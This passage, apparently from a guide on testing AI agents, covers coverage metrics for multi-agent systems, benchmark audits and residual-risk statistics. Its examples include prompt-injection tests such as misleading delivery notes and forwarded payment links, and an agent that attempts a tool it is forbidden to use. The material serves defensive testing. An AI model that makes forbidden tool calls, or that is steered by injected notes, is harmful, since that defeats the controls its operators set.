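- **Delegations.** Every permitted handover from one agent to another happens.

The main example is an airline's customer-service system from OpenAI's published sample code. A triage agent receives the request and passes it to an FAQ agent or a seat-booking agent, and either can hand it back. The FAQ agent may look up answers, and the seat-booking agent may change a seat. The system has three agents and two tools, which makes six possible pairs of agent and tool, two allowed and four restricted. There are also four handovers, two in each direction. The total is 3 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 13 obligations.

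For each obligation, a language model writes a customer message that doesn't name the agent or tool. The test system sends the message and checks its own record for the required event. If the event didn't happen, the model gets the record and tries again, up to five times. In another system, getting one agent to hand a customer to a Spanish-speaking agent took four attempts because the first agent kept answering the request itself.

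In the customer-service system, the tests exercised both allowed tools and all four handovers, and therefore all three agents. None of the four restricted-tool tests made its target agent attempt the forbidden call. But a test aimed at the seat-booking agent led the triage agent to attempt the FAQ lookup, which the triage agent is forbidden to use. The published count is still zero violations out of four because this attempt occurred in a test of a different agent-tool pair.

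A tester who counts only the agents, allowed tools and handovers could report that 9 of 13 obligations were tested, or 69%. Adding the triage agent's attempt makes it 10 of 13, or 77%. Counting every restriction as tested makes it 100%, but under the researchers' definition, a restriction is not tested just because no forbidden call was made. If a request to change a seat goes straight to the seat-booking agent, the test does not show whether the FAQ agent would have tried to change the seat.

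### Checking the total of 403

Kahani and Bagherzadeh tested ten systems with a total of 403 obligations. According to their abstract, the tests exercised 54 of 75 allowed tools (72%) and 36 of 48 delegations (75%), and produced 23 violations from 248 restricted-tool obligations. Adding the 49 agents to these totals gives 49 + 75 + 248 + 48 = 420, which is 17 more than 403.

The paper's detailed results give 45 of 65 allowed tools (69%) and 31 of 41 delegations (76%). These totals do add up to 403 (49 + 65 + 248 + 41), and they match the sums for the ten systems. The abstract's figures are probably left over from an earlier version. The percentages differ little, so readers would notice the error only by checking the denominators.

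Single systems also account for more than half of some totals, which affects how to interpret the results. One investment system accounts for 11 of the 20 allowed tools that the tests missed. Many of these were handovers that the extraction program had listed as tools but that the test system could not call as tools. In the restricted-tool results, one system with 12 agents and 12 tools accounts for 132 of the 248 obligations and had six violations. Without it, the violation rate rises from 9% to 15%.

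A higher number is good for allowed tools and delegations but bad for restricted tools, where it counts attempted forbidden calls. Adding the three numbers would make an unsafe system look better tested. The method also creates no obligation for a pair that the design neither allows nor restricts, so forgetting to declare a restriction removes a test. A system with no declared restrictions has 100% restricted-tool coverage by definition.

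The researchers ran each test campaign once, with the older GPT-4.1 mini and simulated tools, so the rates are rough. An extra test showed that coverage can reveal little about an agent's answers. When a tool returned garbled data, the agent sometimes replied with plausible content based on it, but the test still passed because the agent had called the right tool and had not crashed.

### When a language model sets the total

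Many agent systems have no complete list of permitted behaviour. Hui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, use a language model to build one from the source code and the agents' instructions. Their tool then alters the agents' settings or starting order and favours changes that produce new behaviour. It measures two kinds of coverage:

- Inter-agent coverage is the share of valid orders in which agents can act. In a video-making system, a script writer goes first, then a voice actor and a graphic designer, and finally a director. If the order is fixed, there is one valid path, and a single run can cover it. If the voice actor and designer can swap places, there are two paths, and the same run covers half.
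- Intra-agent coverage is the share of each agent's listed behaviours that appear in the tests. The list includes three kinds of misbehaviour: producing nothing, looping without progress and drifting off the task.

On 16 small open-source applications, FLARE reached 97% inter-agent coverage and 91% intra-agent coverage. It covered all the expected behaviours, so the missing 9% of intra-agent coverage was all misbehaviour. Because the measure includes misbehaviour, an agent that never misbehaved could not reach 100%, however thoroughly it was tested.

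FLARE found 56 failures in the agents' behaviour and five crashes. Another fuzzer had almost the same intra-agent coverage, at 90%, but reported only six crashes. This is partly because it had no oracle for failures in behaviour, so it could have triggered some of the same failures without detecting them.

The coverage figures also depend on the model that FLARE uses. When Hui and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro, intra-agent coverage fell from 91% to 82%, while the number of behavioural failures rose from 56 to 67. FLARE uses the model to help write the list of behaviours, identify which ones occurred and judge the failures, so a change in coverage does not show whether the testing became more or less thorough. A tester who uses this method should have a person check the list, then keep the same list when comparing test runs.

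### The untested code around the model

An agent also contains a lot of ordinary software that reads the model's output, runs tools and enforces rules. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined the developers' own tests for ten widely used agents, including OpenClaw. Code that depends on the model's output made up 22% of the lines but 32% of the branches. On average, the tests covered only 41% of those branches.

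They also examined 700 conditions in this code. The tests never reached 50% of them, exercised only some outcomes of another 25%, and exercised every outcome of 26%. They exercised every outcome for half of the conditions that enforce policies, compared with 18% of those that handle error recovery and 14% of those that coordinate agents. Error recovery and coordination are harder to test because they often depend on what happened earlier in a run.

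The researchers used mutation testing, which means planting small faults in the code to see whether the tests detect them. On average, the tests caught 34% of the faults. About 38% were in code the tests never ran, and another 26% were in code the tests ran without detecting the fault. Kimi Code's tests covered 93% of the relevant lines but still missed 29% of the planted faults.

A bug in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, shows how code can have full branch coverage and still be unsafe. The agent is supposed to remove passwords and keys from its saved history. Its cleaning function handled text and dictionaries inside a list but left everything else unchanged, including nested lists. A test with a harmless number in the list would have covered the branch that leaves items unchanged, but only a test with a secret inside a nested list would have exposed the leak.

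Xiong and colleagues found this bug with a test generator that gives a language model information about how an agent's components fit together. The generator raised branch coverage of the model-dependent code by an average of 25 percentage points and found 88 previously unknown bugs across the agents, 69 of which developers confirmed. In a separate trial on 250 past bugs, its tests detected 43, while two general test generators together detected two. The researchers had given it the function or class that contained each bug.

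### Auditing a safety benchmark

Benchmarks for agent safety are often lists of scenarios, so a perfect score shows only that an agent handled those scenarios. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what three such benchmarks leave out. They turned each benchmark's cases into short safety rules, such as confirming an ambiguous recipient, and added the rules to the agent's instructions. A language model then generated 500 new scenarios for each of 12 environments. A scenario counted as uncovered if an agent behaved unsafely despite the rules.

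In one new scenario, the agent replied to the correct email but took a payment link from a forwarded message in a different conversation. The users in these tests were not attackers, but an attacker could have sent the forwarded message.

The headline result is that the benchmarks left more than 20% of unsafe behaviour uncovered, but the uncovered share ranged from 13% to 78% with GPT-4o mini as the agent. On one of the three benchmarks, it stayed below 20% in every environment with all three main test models.

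The rate also depended heavily on the agent. In the same email environment, it was 56% for GPT-4o mini, 45% for Qwen3-32B and 10% for GPT-5. The benchmark's contents had not changed, so the "uncovered rate" partly measures how well the agent applies the rules to new cases. GPT-5's rate ranged from 7% to 13% across five environments. The automated judge was 91.5% accurate on an earlier task, so its mistakes could account for a good part of rates this low.

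The denominator includes only the scenarios that the model generated, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that these cover every unsafe interaction. The audit is most useful for finding specific gaps. If the invented dispatcher passes a benchmark, the tester could use the same method to generate new delivery notes and add the ones that still cause harm to the test list.

### A coverage table for the delivery robot

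The tester's final report should keep different kinds of coverage separate. A table for the invented robot might look like this, with invented numbers throughout:

| Set | Total | Tested | Coverage | Most important gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry points | 14 | 12 | 86% | Maintenance port, dispatcher's memory |
| Attack paths | 9 | 3 | 33% | Forged satellite signal to closed road |
| Techniques for misleading notes | 34 | 17 | 50% | Notes that imitate tool results |
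| Pairs of conditions | 135 | 130 | 96% | Snow on a crowded pavement |

The report also needs to define "tested" for each row. An entry point might count once test data has reached the first module that reads it. An attack path should count only if the tester followed it on the complete robot, either to the harmful action or to the step that blocked it. A technique might count after the tester has tried ten different notes, whether or not any worked. A pair of conditions might count after only one delivery.

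The techniques need their own row because an attacker can succeed often while using few of them, as AutoPI's results showed. A published catalogue of techniques gives this row a fixed total. The tester should record the catalogue's date and list any successful attack that does not fit it.

One combined percentage would hide most of this detail. For the same tests, adding the rows gives 162 of 192 items, or 84%, while averaging the four percentages gives 66%. The first figure is higher mainly because pairs of conditions make up 70% of the items.

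A combined target would also encourage testers to choose quick tests over important ones. Testing the five missing pairs might take an afternoon and would raise the combined figure from 84% to 87%. Testing the six missing attack paths instead could take weeks and would raise it only to 88%, although one of those paths could put the robot on a closed road. The owner should set a target for each row and require tests of every path that could injure someone, regardless of the percentages.

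## Estimating what the tests missed

A coverage table includes only what someone thought to list, so it can't show how many kinds of failure remain unseen. Testers can use the failures they have found, especially the rare ones, to estimate residual risk, which is the chance that further testing or use would reveal a new kind of failure.

### Testing as species discovery

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count the insect species in a rainforest. They catch a sample, sort it into species, and estimate how many species they missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their statistics to software testing. It treats each test as a captured insect and what the program does in that test as the insect's species. The tester chooses what counts as a species, such as a path through the code, a crash at a particular line or a type of rule violation.

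Testers can estimate how many kinds of failure they missed mainly from the kinds they rarely saw. If every kind has appeared hundreds of times, the tester has probably seen nearly all the kinds that this way of testing can produce. The tester has probably missed some if many of the known kinds have appeared only once.

### The chance of a new kind on the next test

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out how to estimate the probability of something that has never happened while they were breaking the German navy's Enigma ciphers, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. The reasoning behind the Good-Turing estimate takes four steps:

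1. Suppose the tests are independent and all come from the same source. Their order then makes no difference.
2. Pick any test and imagine that it came last. It would have revealed a new kind only if no other test showed that kind.
3. Let f₁ be the number of kinds seen exactly once, and n the number of tests. Exactly f₁ of the n tests would have revealed a new kind if they had come last.
4. The next test is in almost the same position as the last one, so its chance of revealing a new kind is about f₁/n.

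Suppose a tester sends the invented delivery robot's dispatcher 2,000 independently generated notes. The failures fall into 40 kinds, of which 12 appeared once and 6 appeared twice. The chance that the next note causes a new kind of failure is about 12/2,000, or 0.6%, so the tester can expect to send roughly 167 more notes before finding one. The 0.6% estimate is rough because only 12 kinds appeared once, and a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.1% to 1.1%.

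### The total number of kinds

The Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, uses the kinds seen twice as well. Suppose all the rare kinds are equally rare, and each turns up λ times on average in a campaign of this length. For every kind seen once, there should then be about 1/λ kinds that the tests missed. For every kind seen twice, there should be about 2/λ seen once. If f₂ is the number seen twice, then 1/λ is about f₁/(2f₂), which gives

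missed kinds ≈ f₁² / (2f₂)

In the example, this is 144/12 = 12. The estimated total is 40 + 12 = 52, so the tester has found about 77% of the kinds.

If some rare kinds are much rarer than others, the true number missed tends to be higher than the estimate, so Chao1 is best read as a lower bound. Small differences in the counts can also change the estimate a lot. If only two kinds had appeared twice, the estimated total would be 76 and the share found 53%.

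Böhme also gives formulas for predicting the results of more testing. Another 2,000 notes should reveal seven or eight new kinds and reduce the chance of a new kind on the next note to about 0.2%. The owner can compare that gain with the cost of the tests. The estimates don't include severity, so one of the missing kinds could be worse than all 40 already found.

### When no test fails

If a separate campaign of 2,000 independent tests produced no failures, f₁ would be zero and the Good-Turing estimate would also be zero. That is too optimistic, because a rare failure could easily have stayed hidden. The tester can instead ask how high the failure rate p could be before 2,000 clean tests became an unlikely result:

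(1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives p ≈ 0.15%, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate per test. For large campaigns, this bound is approximately three divided by the number of tests.

The bound may be too weak if the attacker can make many attempts. At a failure rate of 0.15%, an attacker who sent 2,000 similar notes would have a 95% chance of opening the hatch. To show that this chance is at most 5%, the tester would need about 117,000 tests without a failure.

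The tests also have to be independent. If the 2,000 runs were 20 notes repeated 100 times each, the tester would have tried only 20 different notes. Even if none of them ever worked, as many as 14% of the notes from the same source could still be dangerous.

Böhme offers another way to use a campaign that found no failures, which is to count new behaviour of any kind. A failure that has never occurred must belong to a kind of behaviour not yet seen, so the next test is at least as likely to reveal new behaviour as it is to reveal a new failure.

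### Results on real programs

Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, and treated each path through the code as a species. AFL found no crashes. The counts changed as follows:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
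| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

AFL's display of the time since the last new path was misleading. It showed 18 minutes at the earlier point and 31 seconds at the later one, although discoveries had become about ten times rarer.

The estimated share of paths found was less accurate at first. At 12 hours, the counts implied a total of about 6,370 paths, of which AFL had found 78%. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408, so the true share at 12 hours was probably closer to 91%.

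In a larger trial, Böhme ran ten 100-hour campaigns on each of six programs. The average estimate of the total came within 10% of its final value in 12 hours for four programs and 48 hours for the other two. Because that final value was also an estimate, the trial shows that the estimates stabilized but doesn't establish whether they were accurate.

For the XML library libxml2, the estimated total after 48 hours was about 9,900 paths, but AFL found an average of 10,846 when Böhme extended the campaigns to 800 hours. In one of the libjpeg-turbo campaigns, the count seemed to level off at about 2,000 paths, and a tester who stopped then would have thought the job was nearly finished, but it jumped to 2,500 after about 65 hours.

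Researchers rarely know how much of a large program's code is reachable, so these estimates are hard to check. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes two tests. The first uses artificial programs whose reachable code is known in advance. The second divides the same fuzzing data into different time intervals, such as 15 minutes and an hour. The choice of interval should make little difference to the estimate, so a large change would suggest that the estimator may be unreliable.

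### Decision paths in language-model agents

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies Chao1 to language-model agents. A decision path is the sequence of actions an agent takes and the tools it uses, such as reading a note, planning a route and calling the unlock tool. Path coverage is the number of different paths observed divided by the Chao1 estimate of the total, so it can be calculated even when nobody can list every path. For agents with an explicit workflow diagram, Bhardwaj suggests counting the possible paths up to a fixed length instead.

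Coverage measured this way can fall when a test finds something new. Suppose a tester has found 40 paths, 12 of them seen once and 6 seen twice. The estimated total is 52, so coverage is 77%. If the next run follows a new path, the tester has 41 paths, 13 of them seen once. The estimated total rises to about 55, and coverage falls to 74%. Coverage falls because the new path is evidence that more remain, not because the tests have become worse.

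Bhardwaj argues that coverage approaches 100% as the number of observed paths grows. This holds only if the number of possible paths is finite, which Bhardwaj acknowledges may not be true for open-ended agents. If the dispatcher can retry a failed tool call any number of times, each extra retry creates a new path. The tester could treat all retries as one step, but this might hide a fault that appears only on the fifth attempt.

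Path coverage also doesn't show whether the agent behaved well. To check this, *AgentAssay* runs each test repeatedly and gives a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. Suppose an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time. If it succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 79% to 96%, which includes 85%, so the result is inconclusive. If it succeeds in 180 of 200 runs, the lower end of the interval is just above 85%, so the agent passes.

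### A bound for a fixed set of attacks

Species statistics describe testing without repairs. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study what happens when developers fix each failure as testers find it. They consider a fixed, finite set of N attacks and make three assumptions:

- In every round of testing, each attack that still works has at least a probability ε of being found, whatever happened in earlier rounds.
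- Developers repair every attack that testers find before the next round.
- Later updates never undo a repair.

An attack then survives one round with a probability of at most 1 − ε, and t rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. Adding this up over all N attacks gives

probability that any attack still works after t rounds ≤ N(1 − ε)ᵗ

For N = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the bound first falls below 5% after 986 rounds. The team can then be at least 95% confident that it has found and repaired every attack in the set, provided the repairs hold. The rounds don't have to be independent, so testers can change their methods as they learn, as long as every remaining attack keeps its minimum chance of discovery.

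The number of rounds depends much more on ε than on N. Ten times as many attacks would raise it only to 1,215, but a tenfold drop in ε would raise it to 9,899. ε is also harder to know, because it must hold for the attack that is hardest to find, and the attacks testers have already found are likely to be the easier ones. An attack with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovery per round would have about a 91% chance of remaining undiscovered after 986 rounds.

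The set of attacks may also grow. If an agent can read longer conversations, attackers can use messages that would not have fitted before. Majumdar and Chavan show that if the set grows endlessly, a team can eventually repair each attack and still always have at least one open, which is enough for an attacker.

### Duplicates and false alarms

All the species estimates depend on sorting failures into the right kinds, and duplicates are hard to recognise. Suppose six of the 12 kinds seen once were just new wordings of common failures. The tests would then have found 34 distinct kinds, with six seen once and six seen twice. The estimated chance of finding a new kind would halve to 0.3%, the estimated total would fall from 52 to 37, and the estimated share found would rise from 77% to 92%.

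A judge that raises false alarms can have the same effect, because its mistakes may look like failures that appear only once. Merging too many failures into one kind is more dangerous, because two separate faults can look like one common fault and make the testing seem more complete than it is. Before calculating anything, the tester should therefore check by hand the kinds of failure seen only once or twice. In the example, there are only 24 such failures to review.

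The estimates also exclude any failure that the oracle can't recognise. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) gives the example of a fuzzer that triggers an attack on user privileges but has no check to detect it. If the robot's tester checks only the hatch, the 52 estimated kinds do not include notes that make the dispatcher reveal a customer's address.

### Tests that learn from earlier tests

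Coverage-guided fuzzers build new inputs from earlier ones, so their tests are not independent. Each discovery makes nearby behaviour easier to reach, so the chance of finding a particular fault can rise during the campaign. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the ordinary estimates substantially understate the risk in such campaigns. A tester who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might have needed to continue for orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk fell that low.

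They proposed two kinds of correction. The Reset estimator counts only what has happened since the fuzzer last added inputs to its pool. The Mean Local estimator keeps separate counts for each input in the pool, estimates the chance that altering that input would reveal something new, and averages these estimates, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each input. Mean Local was more accurate, while Reset sometimes still understated the risk.

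Another error can make the risk look too high. When testers count lines or blocks of code as species, one test can discover hundreds of them at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an invented example in which the hundredth test enters a long, unexplored part of a program. The number of blocks seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the Good-Turing formula gives 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the tests that contain at least one such block. Three of the hundred tests do, so the estimate is 3%.

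They compared the two methods on eight programs, with 20 campaigns of 24 hours each and the fuzzer's feedback switched off. To measure the true chance of reaching new code, they ran as many further inputs again and counted how many did so. The table shows the average error for four of the programs, as a percentage of the true value:

| Program | Good-Turing | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sqlite3 | 850% | 14% |
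| Libxml2 | 71% | 11% |
| Libpng | 162% | 110% |
| Libpcap | 1,587% | 471% |

Across all eight programs, the correction cut the median error to a fifth of its previous level. In tests on four programs with real bugs, it brought the estimated chance of finding a bug 10 to 100 times closer to the truth. Its accuracy still varied widely, and for Libpcap the average error was almost five times the true value. When Lee and Böhme combined the correction with Mean Local for fuzzers that use feedback, the error was up to ten times lower than with earlier estimators.

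These experiments used conventional programs, so they don't show how well the corrections would work for an agent. VeriGrey's search, which keeps notes that produce new tool sequences, has the same problem with independence. A simple precaution is to run two separate campaigns on the robot. One is a guided search for as many failures as possible. The other uses randomly generated notes, chosen without feedback, to provide the numbers for the estimate.

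### Systems that change

The estimates assume that the chance of each behaviour stays the same throughout the campaign. A repair, a new map or an updated language model can change it. Bhardwaj describes a scenario in which a customer-service agent sends 93% of requests to the right place on Monday but only 71% on Wednesday, because the provider updated the model without notice. The tester should therefore restart the counts after any change that could affect decisions.

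The tests themselves can also change the system. If the dispatcher remembers earlier notes, the result of test 500 may depend on test 499. Böhme recommends restoring the complete system to the same state before every test. This makes the statistics usable, but the tests then miss attacks that plant a false permission during one delivery and exploit it during the next. To include those attacks, the tester can treat two consecutive deliveries as one test and restore the system after each pair.

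### Attackers who search differently

An estimate applies only to the inputs that the tester's method can generate, with roughly the frequencies at which it generates them. Böhme compares this to a net that can't catch insects smaller than its mesh. An attacker can use a different method, so the estimate may not cover the inputs they try.

The computer scientist John Rushby raised a related objection in 1992. Engineers can test a bridge at a few loads and infer how it will behave at the loads in between, but a tiny change in input can completely change how software behaves. Böhme replies that the newer statistics do not assume that similar inputs produce similar behaviour, and that important behaviour in typical programs rarely depends on a condition that is almost never met.

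That reply is stronger for accidents than for attacks. Suppose the dispatcher unlocks the hatch for any note containing a forgotten eight-letter test password. A random string of eight letters would match it about once in 209 billion tries, so the password would have almost no effect on the estimated risk. But a thief who found it in the source code could unlock the hatch with one order.

Long campaigns do miss faults that other people find. Exiv2, a library that reads image metadata, has been in Google's continuous fuzzing service for more than three years, yet researchers have kept reporting new vulnerabilities in it, according to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*.

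Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, objects to counting undiscovered vulnerabilities, arguing from the theory of computation that their supply is essentially unlimited. What counts as a vulnerability also depends on the owner's security policy, which can change. Spring therefore recommends investing in fast repairs and in systems that can withstand a successful attack.

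This objection applies more strongly to Chao1 than to Good-Turing. Chao1 estimates a finite total, while Good-Turing estimates the chance that the next test will find something new, which is meaningful even if the list never ends. Chao1 can still help a tester decide whether to continue a campaign, as long as nobody presents its total as the number of vulnerabilities in the product.

The tester can check how far an estimate depends on the search method by using a second attacker that works differently. In the example, the first campaign found 40 kinds of failure, from which the tester estimated a total of 52. If the second attacker found 20 kinds, of which only five were already known, there would be at least 55. The estimate would be too low, and the tester should plan further searches with other kinds of attacker.
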